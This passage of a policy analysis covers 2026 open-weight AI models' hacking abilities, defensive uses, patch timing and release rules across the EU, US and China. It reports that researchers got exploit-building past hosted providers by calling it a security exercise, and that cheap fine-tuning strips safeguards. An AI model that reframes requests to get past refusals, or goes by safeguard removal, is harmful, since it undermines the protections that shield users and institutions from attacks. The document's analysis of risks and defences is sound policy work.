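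Closed models had shown this ability months earlier. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. GLM-5.3's six out of six is not a better result, because it needed only one way into each release, whereas Anthropic counted individual fixes. Anthropic also found that its public models could build some of these exploits with their safeguards off. In October, a model capable of such work became available for anyone to download.

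The experiment doesn't measure GLM-5.3's marginal risk, because Epoch AI reported no results for older open-weight models on the same task. The experiment also didn't depend on running the model privately. The team paid for access through online services and described the task as a security exercise, and no provider, including Z.ai, blocked it.

### What defenders do with the same weights

After closed services blocked its attempts to analyse the July break-in, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to work through more than 17,000 recorded actions, reconstruct what had happened and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of days. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack, but stresses that it doesn't oppose safeguards on closed models.

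The marginal-risk method can also measure this benefit. A closed model could probably have done the analysis if its provider had allowed it. GLM-5.2's advantages were that nobody could refuse the request and that the stolen passwords in the logs stayed inside the company. If developers of closed models found a way to approve emergency requests within minutes, only the privacy advantage would remain.

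The largest defensive gains in 2026 came from closed models. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting early access to Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations in Anthropic's early-access programme together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

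Restricted programmes leave many people out. The programmer antirez argues that open-source maintainers without access miss bugs they could otherwise find, while attackers can get access to frontier models or train open-weight ones for hacking. Open-weight models can help these maintainers, but only after they catch up with closed frontier models. In July, Cisco released Antares, a set of open-weight models designed to find vulnerabilities in code.

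Even with equal access, defenders may benefit less than attackers. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued this in September (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He thinks AI systems that defend networks autonomously aren't yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker's agent can fail a thousand times with little consequence, but a defensive agent that disconnects the wrong server could shut down a hospital ward.

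Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, is more optimistic. According to The Next Web, he says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Neither is a neutral judge, since Delangue's company depends on open models and SaferAI campaigns for stricter safety.

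Delangue's argument works best where one organisation can update everyone's software. Epoch AI told Mozilla about a previously unpublished flaw that GLM-5.3 had used, and Mozilla fixed it for all Firefox users in its release of 27 October. Papadatos's reply is stronger for hospitals, factories and small companies, which have to install and test changes themselves. The NCSC's finding that attackers mostly exploit familiar weaknesses supports Papadatos here, because defences against those weaknesses already exist and many organisations still haven't adopted them.

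### 153 novices in a laboratory

In biology, the main question about marginal risk is whether a model can replace years of training. Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that murderous doctors are rare partly because people who spend years learning medicine also absorb its ethics. AI could give dangerous abilities to people with neither the training nor the ethics. Schneier doubts that guardrails can prevent this for long as small, cheap open models spread.

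*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested part of this worry in a randomised trial. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a core set of tasks in a laboratory, some with help from AI models and others with only the internet. The completion rate was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without, which is not a significant difference. This is much better evidence than a written test because participants had to carry out the procedures themselves.

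So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from the models. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI was a slight hindrance, to 2.62.

The trial is fairly reassuring about complete novices using open-weight models as capable as the closed models of mid-2025. It doesn't cover trained biologists who lack one particular skill, and they may gain more from good advice. It is also weak evidence about the open-weight models of late 2026, which are more capable than the models in the trial. Practical laboratory skill may still hold novices back, but only a new trial with current models could measure how much.

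### When a few months are enough

In computer security, the preparation window has lasted several months. Whether defenders can use it for a particular flaw depends on a simple condition:

time to find the flaw + time to fix it + time to install the fix < preparation window

About 143 days passed between the launch of Mythos Preview on 7 April and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. That was enough time for Mozilla to find and fix hundreds of old bugs, and Firefox normally installs updates automatically. But a hospital that can update a scanner's software only once a year could have known about a flaw for the whole period and still been vulnerable at the end.

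But Mozilla's head start didn't stop GLM-5.3 from breaking into Firefox in September and October. Developers keep adding code and finding flaws, and each published fix starts a new race that lasts days rather than months. What matters then is how long a computer stays unpatched after an attacker has a working exploit:

exposure = time until the fix is installed − time needed to build an exploit

Windows updates typically take seven days to reach 90% of the computers an organisation manages, and forced restarts usually come only on day 11, according to SecurityWeek. Mythos Preview built all eight of its working Windows exploits within 18 hours. The table compares those 18 hours with the three weeks a hypothetical human expert needs. It also includes a hypothetical hospital machine that gets its update after 60 days.

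| Fix installed after | Exposure if an exploit takes 3 weeks | Exposure if it takes 18 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | none | about 6 days |
| 11 days | none | about 10 days |
| 60 days | 39 days | about 59 days |

Faster exploits matter most to organisations that used to patch in time. The hospital was already exposed for more than a month, so its exposure grows by only about half, though it may now face many more attackers. Digital Today cites a Google report of real attacks that began about 20 hours and less than 10 hours after two flaws were disclosed, but it doesn't say whether the attackers used AI.

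Organizations have good reasons to patch slowly. Staff often have to test updates to avoid crashes, and many fixes require downtime (Axios, *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*, 2026). AI also adds to their workload by finding more flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. The same article says that experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation by early November.

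Each of those fixes protects people who install it, but also gives attackers a clue to the flaw in unpatched copies. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says the company ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update slowly. This secrecy helps less when a model can learn enough from the corrected code. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping the fixes themselves private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome have both moved to weekly updates, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

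An organisation can get lasting value from a window of a few months by using it to speed up its patching. If the hospital in the table cut its delay from 60 days to 7, its exposure to an exploit that takes 18 hours to develop would fall from about 59 days to 6. That reduction would apply to every later flaw, whichever model the attacker used. On 1 December, the NCSC advised organisations to patch within hours and put fewer systems on the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. If nobody can update a scanner quickly, disconnecting it from the internet may be the only useful step the hospital can finish in time.

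## What follows for rules on releasing model weights?

The EU, the United States and China all allow developers to publish the weights of powerful models. The EU attaches safety duties to the most powerful ones. American federal policy encourages open weights and reportedly leaves them out of its voluntary safety tests, and China's rules mostly concern the content AI services provide to the public. Since people can strip safeguards cheaply and open models trail closed ones by only a few months in capability, the evidence best supports testing leading models without their safeguards before release and strengthening defences that work against any model. Long delays and bans achieve much less if only one country adopts them.

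### Europe's exemption and where it stops

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, once a developer makes them available in Europe. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), uploading weights to a public repository for download in the EU counts as making the model available. The duties fall on the developer rather than the repository, even if the developer is in China and charges nothing.

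Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. They don't have to prepare technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't need a European representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because weights reveal little about either. The EU amended parts of the Act in 2026, but the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which shows the law as of 27 July, marks no change to the exemption.

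The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of such models must notify the Commission and take steps to make them safe and secure, even if the models are open source. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

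The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 7.8 × 10^24 operations, just under the line. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so they can be much more capable without using more computing power. Muse Spark Open, which uses 42 billion parameters per token, would reach the line only after training on about 40 trillion tokens. The Commission can also designate models below the line.

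The exemption also depends on the licence, which must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model with almost no restrictions. GLM-5.2's MIT licence should qualify. GLM-5.3's licence probably doesn't, because it requires a security review of some large hosts. Z.ai could therefore have to provide more documents and appoint a representative because it added a safety condition. That burden is small, but it discourages developers from adding such conditions.

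Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained on 18 trillion tokens, that means training on about 6 trillion more. The fine-tuning attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models used 305 million, about 20,000 times fewer. The one-third threshold is only indicative, and the Commission could argue that removing safeguards significantly changes a model's systemic risk. But the guidelines are based on the assumption that a change has to be large to be important, and safeguard removal is a clear exception.

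The EU's voluntary code of practice recognises that developers can't monitor misuse of published weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the code encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model.

### American policy since 2024

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, studied whether the government should restrict open weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model*, the NTIA concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restrictions, but recommended building the capacity to monitor the risks and act if they grew. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further in favour of openness, encouraging open-weight models and leaving the decision to release them with developers.

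The government took up the subject again because of models' hacking abilities. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gives officials access to certain models up to 30 days before release, according to Xinhua's Chinese service. In August, the administration showed companies a framework for testing these models. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the administration asks developers to submit only closed American models with leading hacking abilities, and exempts open-weight models from American companies. The tests are voluntary, though executives told Ramkumar that skipping them would be risky.

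These details come from unnamed people who knew about the framework. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covers among the things outsiders didn't know. Xinhua also reported in August that open-weight models could face review later if their abilities jumped.

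By September, American politicians were discussing much harsher measures against Chinese models but had not adopted them. Lawfare describes proposals to make companies liable for hosting the models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that sanctions were "on the table".

California and New York have passed their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026 and has no exemption for open weights. It requires developers to publish safety information about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and the largest companies must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. Both laws should narrow the practice gap by making developers disclose more, but neither requires testing a model with its safeguards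 removed.

### What China encourages and regulates

President Xi Jinping has backed open weights while stressing "human control" over AI, according to The Next Web. China's Interim Measures of 2023 cover services whether they are built on open-weight or closed models. Özcan and colleagues say these rules mainly address content, intellectual property and users' rights, and focus less on testing for dangerous abilities.

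The measures apply to services offered to the public in China. A company can therefore face close scrutiny of its chatbot's political answers to Chinese users, but much less scrutiny of how foreign attackers could use its weights. However, Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that the government might restrict releases to protect its strategic interests.

### The case for no special rule

Without a special rule, developers decide what to publish, and ordinary criminal law deals with people who misuse it. Much of the technology industry wants to keep something close to this arrangement. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that on 24 July 2026, 32 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, asked American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. Lawfare later put the number of supporters at over 230.

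The letter's best argument is that if a few companies control all advanced AI, a fault or a bad decision at one of them affects everyone who depends on it, and customers have nowhere else to go. The text published by Microsoft (2026) adds that many more people can find and fix weaknesses in an open-weight model. It asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". It also says that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and Hugging Face's experience in July supports this.

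Many of the letter's signers have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft rents out servers. But opposition to a ban goes beyond companies that gain from open weights. Anthropic hadn't signed the letter four days after its publication, according to ComplexDiscovery, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that it also opposes a blanket ban. The practical dispute is mostly about conditions for releasing the most capable models.

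Waiting for demonstrated harm is a poor rule for open-weight models because released weights can't be recalled. By the time the harm is clear, the model that caused it is on thousands of computers, and a new rule can affect only later models. Developers also judge their own releases. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks of gpt-oss without publishing comparable tests.

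Supporters of openness can reply that dangerous abilities have usually appeared in closed models first, so governments can watch those models and step in before open-weight ones catch up. That was roughly the NTIA's position. It is reasonable for hacking as long as attacks mostly exploit familiar weaknesses that good practice would fix, but it is much less convincing for biology, where one successful attack could be catastrophic and nobody has a good estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

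### Testing the model an attacker would have

A testing rule would require developers of leading models to train a copy of each model to be harmful and test it before publishing the weights, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. An outside body would check the method and the results.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* calls for evidence on whether safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning, and argues that testing the original weights provides little information about altered copies. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the US government should extend its risk review to open-weight models. Adding them to the current framework would be a start, but the gpt-oss results showed that testing only the released version can be misleading.

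The main drawback of requiring a test is its cost to small developers. A good test requires specialists, computing power and dangerous training material, and a university releasing a modest model could not afford any of them. A cheap screening test would solve much of this problem, because only models that score close to or above the best existing open-weight ones would need the full test, perhaps a dozen releases a year.

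Attackers may find better methods after the release, so critics can also say that the test gives false comfort. The results should therefore count as a minimum estimate of the risk. Even so, an estimate from the stripped model is far more useful than a refusal rate that anyone can undo for a few hundred dollars. Testing also works whether or not researchers find lasting safeguards. If a safeguard survives, the test will show it, and the developer will have a good argument for release.

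A test doesn't protect anyone by itself. Someone has to decide in advance what result would stop or change a release.

### Drawing a line

A capability threshold provides that decision. The basic idea, as Henry Papadatos of SaferAI put it, is that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model*, by Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain, turns this idea into three levels of access. Models for learning would have open weights. Models for research and business could have open or restricted weights, depending on how capable they are. Nobody could download the most powerful models.

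Toh and Jain would rate each model on its capability, autonomy, the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. The highest rating would decide the model's level. A moderately capable model that can act alone for long periods could therefore reach the top level, even if its scores on ordinary tests wouldn't put it there.

Almost any threshold for restricting the release of weights has drawbacks. Training computation is easy to measure but is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Testing for dangerous abilities directly is a better guide, but someone has to decide how much hacking ability is too much, and most of that ability is also useful to programmers. A threshold set too low would take good open-weight coding models away from hospitals and small companies while criminals used older or foreign ones.

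Supporters can answer that other industries set similar thresholds under uncertainty and revise them. They could also define the threshold by a concrete task, such as completing a realistic network attack without help, instead of by a score that loses its meaning as tests change.

Thresholds probably suit biology better than hacking. A developer whose model exceeds a biological threshold might get back under it by filtering the training data, since filtering has kept specialised knowledge out of small models fairly well. Developers don't yet have that option for hacking. When Moonshot removed security material, it eliminated only about a sixth of the improvement in exploit-building, so complying with a hacking threshold would mostly mean withholding the weights.

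### Delays and restricted downloads

In a delayed release, the developer first offers the model through its own service or to selected defenders, and publishes the weights later. Z.ai voluntarily delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks. A rule could require a longer delay for models that do badly in tests, so that software companies can find and fix flaws before the weights are published.

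Delaying a release helps defenders only until another developer publishes the weights of a similar model. If six companies are within two months of one another, making one of them wait six months gives defenders about two months. The developer's own service also needs safeguards during the delay, or attackers can pay for access to the model there. Even so, a few weeks can be valuable to an organisation that has a specific list of flaws to fix, and the developer loses little by waiting.

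The other version permanently limits downloads to people whose identity and purpose have been checked. Özcan and colleagues suggest this for some future models in high-stakes fields. It would keep many of the benefits for researchers, who could still inspect and modify the weights on their own machines.

Restricting downloads fails if even one recipient leaks the weights. If each of 20 recipients has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking them in a year, the risk of at least one leak is about 10% a year. With 200 recipients, it is 63%. Restricted downloads can therefore work for a small group of laboratories but not as a substitute for general release. The European Commission's guidelines allow developers to verify users and keep the open-source exemption, but only if the licence lets those users redistribute the model, so the first person to pass the check could legally post the weights for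 everyone.

### Hosts and cloud providers

Most people don't run the largest models at home. The smallest practical set-up for GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to the German AI site KIberblick. Users therefore tend to rent a server or pay a company that hosts the model, and governments can regulate both kinds of business.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, argues that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. A law could require companies that sell access to a powerful open-weight model to screen requests, keep records and investigate suspicious customers, much as closed developers do. It could also require sites such as Hugging Face to take down copies with their safeguards removed. Cloud companies that only rent out servers could check who their large customers are.

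Some of these duties can achieve more than others. A company that hosts the model can see and filter requests, but one that rents out a bare server usually can't see what runs on it. Inspecting customers' work would destroy the privacy that makes open weights valuable to hospitals and law firms. Three processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each would meet GLM-5.3's minimum memory requirement. If each rents for $4 an hour, an attacker with a false identity could avoid every filter for $12 an hour.

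Host duties should therefore stop casual misuse reasonably well. They would be less effective against models small enough to run on a laptop, or against organised groups with their own hardware. They could also hurt defenders. A host that blocked all exploit code would have been no use to Hugging Face in July, so the rules would need a fast way for companies under attack to get an exemption.

### Paying for defence

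Governments can also fund defenses that work whatever model the attacker uses. In computer security, they can help hospitals and small companies install fixes within hours or days. In biology, Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening by companies that make DNA to order, so that someone with good instructions for building a virus still can't buy the parts.

The signatories of the July letter favour defence over restrictions. People who want restrictions rarely object to defence, but the two sides disagree about whether it is enough. Even with better funding, hospitals won't quickly replace scanners that can't take updates. Relying on defence also shifts the burden from developers who publish a dangerous model to everyone who has to protect themselves from it.

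This objection is a good reason to ask developers to contribute, for example by giving defenders early access, but it isn't a good reason to spend less. No release rule can withdraw weights that are already public, so the hospital would need faster fixes even if every developer stopped publishing.

### What each option depends on

The options rest on different assumptions about the capability lag and about safeguards:

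| Option | Does it need the capability lag to last? | Does it need safeguards to survive modification? | What else does it need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | yes, so that closed models give a warning | no, if outside defences are good enough | harm that is reversible or limited |
| Testing without safeguards | no | no | an agreed response to bad results |
| Capability threshold | no | only if developers are to comply without withholding weights | similar rules in other countries |
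| Delayed release | no, because the delay creates its own window | no | no similar release in the meantime |
| Restricted downloads | no | no | recipients who don't leak the weights |
| Duties on hosts | no | no | models too large for ordinary computers |
| Early access for defenders | yes | no | defenders who can use the time |
| Faster patching and DNA screening | no | no | money, staff and equipment |

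Only two options, testing before release and waiting without a rule, depend directly on the lag. People who think open-weight models will soon catch up have more reason to want testing, because they can't count on each danger appearing in a closed model first. If the lag stays at several months, governments have time to watch and respond, so the case for waiting is stronger.

Lasting safeguards would most change the case for thresholds. If developers could reliably remove dangerous biological knowledge from large models, a strict biological threshold would take very little away from ordinary users. Today, such a threshold might force a developer to release a much weaker model or none at all.

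### GLM-5.3 under three rules

GLM-5.3 launched on 14 August 2026, and Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. CAISI, part of the American government, published its assessment of the model's hacking ability on 17 September, as Fasano and colleagues note. That was 20 days after the weights came out.

A testing rule would have required that assessment before release. The copy with its safeguards removed might not have done much better than GLM-5.3's published 54% on ExploitBench, since the previous version already attempted every exploit task CAISI gave it. But the testers would also have trained the copy further in hacking, which could have revealed greater capabilities.

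The decision would then have depended on the threshold. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, in results that AsiaOne reported in late October. A rule that withheld any model able to complete one such attack would have blocked its release, while a rule that withheld only models able to complete most of them would have allowed it. Both thresholds are defensible, so a regulator should choose one before seeing the results.

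A 90-day delay from launch would have withheld the weights until 12 November, 76 days longer than Z.ai did. But on 4 November Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which solved 81% of Moonshot's own exploit tasks. If the two models are similarly dangerous, the rule would have given defenders at most 68 extra days. Many organisations could install a season's updates in that time, but they would still have to patch each new flaw before attackers exploited it.

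The delay wouldn't have stopped Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, in which the team used GLM-5.3 through paid services and no provider blocked the work. A duty on hosts would have applied to those services, and filters that recognised exploit-building would have forced an attacker in the same position to disguise the task or set up a private server. Restricting both hosted use, which is easier, and private use of GLM-5.3 would therefore have required both a delay and host duties.

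The answer is less certain under European law. GLM-5.3's licence probably excludes it from the open-source exemption, but the heavier safety duties apply only if the model counts as having systemic risk. Its hacking ability would be a good reason for the Commission to designate it as a systemic-risk model, even if its training compute fell below the threshold.

### When the best weights come from abroad

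The strongest open-weight models in December 2026 are Chinese, which limits what an American rule can do. Amazon's Ergo is less capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an American rule that stopped Amazon from publishing it would not have changed how capable the best downloadable model is. The open-weight frontier would jump immediately if Anthropic published Claude Fable 5.2. A national threshold therefore matters most for companies that keep their weights closed. A threshold set just above the best foreign open-weight model would barely affect the American companies that already publish weights.

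Governments can also try to block foreign models. Opponents say that only law-abiding users would obey a ban. The article in Tech Policy Press argues that most people would get a banned model from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on an American company's servers, both of which the law can regulate. This is right about ordinary users and most businesses, but the argument is much weaker for a foreign criminal group, which can download the weights elsewhere and attack American targets from abroad.

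The EU can pressure foreign developers through access to its market. Under the Commission's guidelines, if Z.ai clearly excluded the EU from its licence to avoid the Act, any European company that built GLM-5.3 into a product would take on the developer's duties. Few companies would want to take on those duties for a model they hadn't trained, so Z.ai would have a commercial reason to comply.

Export controls can stop an American company from sending weights abroad, but publishing weights makes them available to everyone. To comply, a developer would have to check each user's identity, which an article in Just Security says would destroy the core of open access. The article favors deciding model by model instead. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still reduce risk if they apply at the right chokepoints.

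A rule that made American companies stop releasing weights would also have drawbacks. Developers around the world would build on Chinese models even more than they do now, and the United States would lose influence over how safe those models are. For this reason, Hedlin wants the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority. Arena's December test gives this argument some support, because its best-behaved open-weight model, Inkling 2 Small, was American. But the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came second, and people can remove the safeguards from any of these models, so the loss would fall mainly on honest users.

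The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for American developers of open-weight models, which would protect them from certain claims if they met set conditions. One condition could be testing the model without its safeguards and publishing the results. This would give developers a reason to run the test without forbidding any release. But people harmed by a model would find it harder to sue, so the test would have to be demanding enough to justify the protection.

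Other countries have a different worry, because most of them can't train a leading model. Open weights let their governments and companies run advanced AI without depending on an American or Chinese provider. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* considers how much of this independence they would lose if releases stopped. These countries are also exposed to attacks that use the same weights, often with fewer security staff, and they have no say in what Z.ai or Amazon publishes.

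An agreement between the United States and China would solve more of the problem than either country's rules alone. China also has hospitals, banks and laboratories to protect, so it has something to gain from keeping the most dangerous weights private. Compliance would be easier to check than for most AI agreements, because published weights are visible to everyone, while secret training is hard to detect. The two governments would still have to agree on a threshold for withholding weights, and China would be giving up more, since its companies lead in open-weight models and American companies lead in closed ones. A shared testing method would be a more realistic start, because each country could use it without promising to withhold anything.
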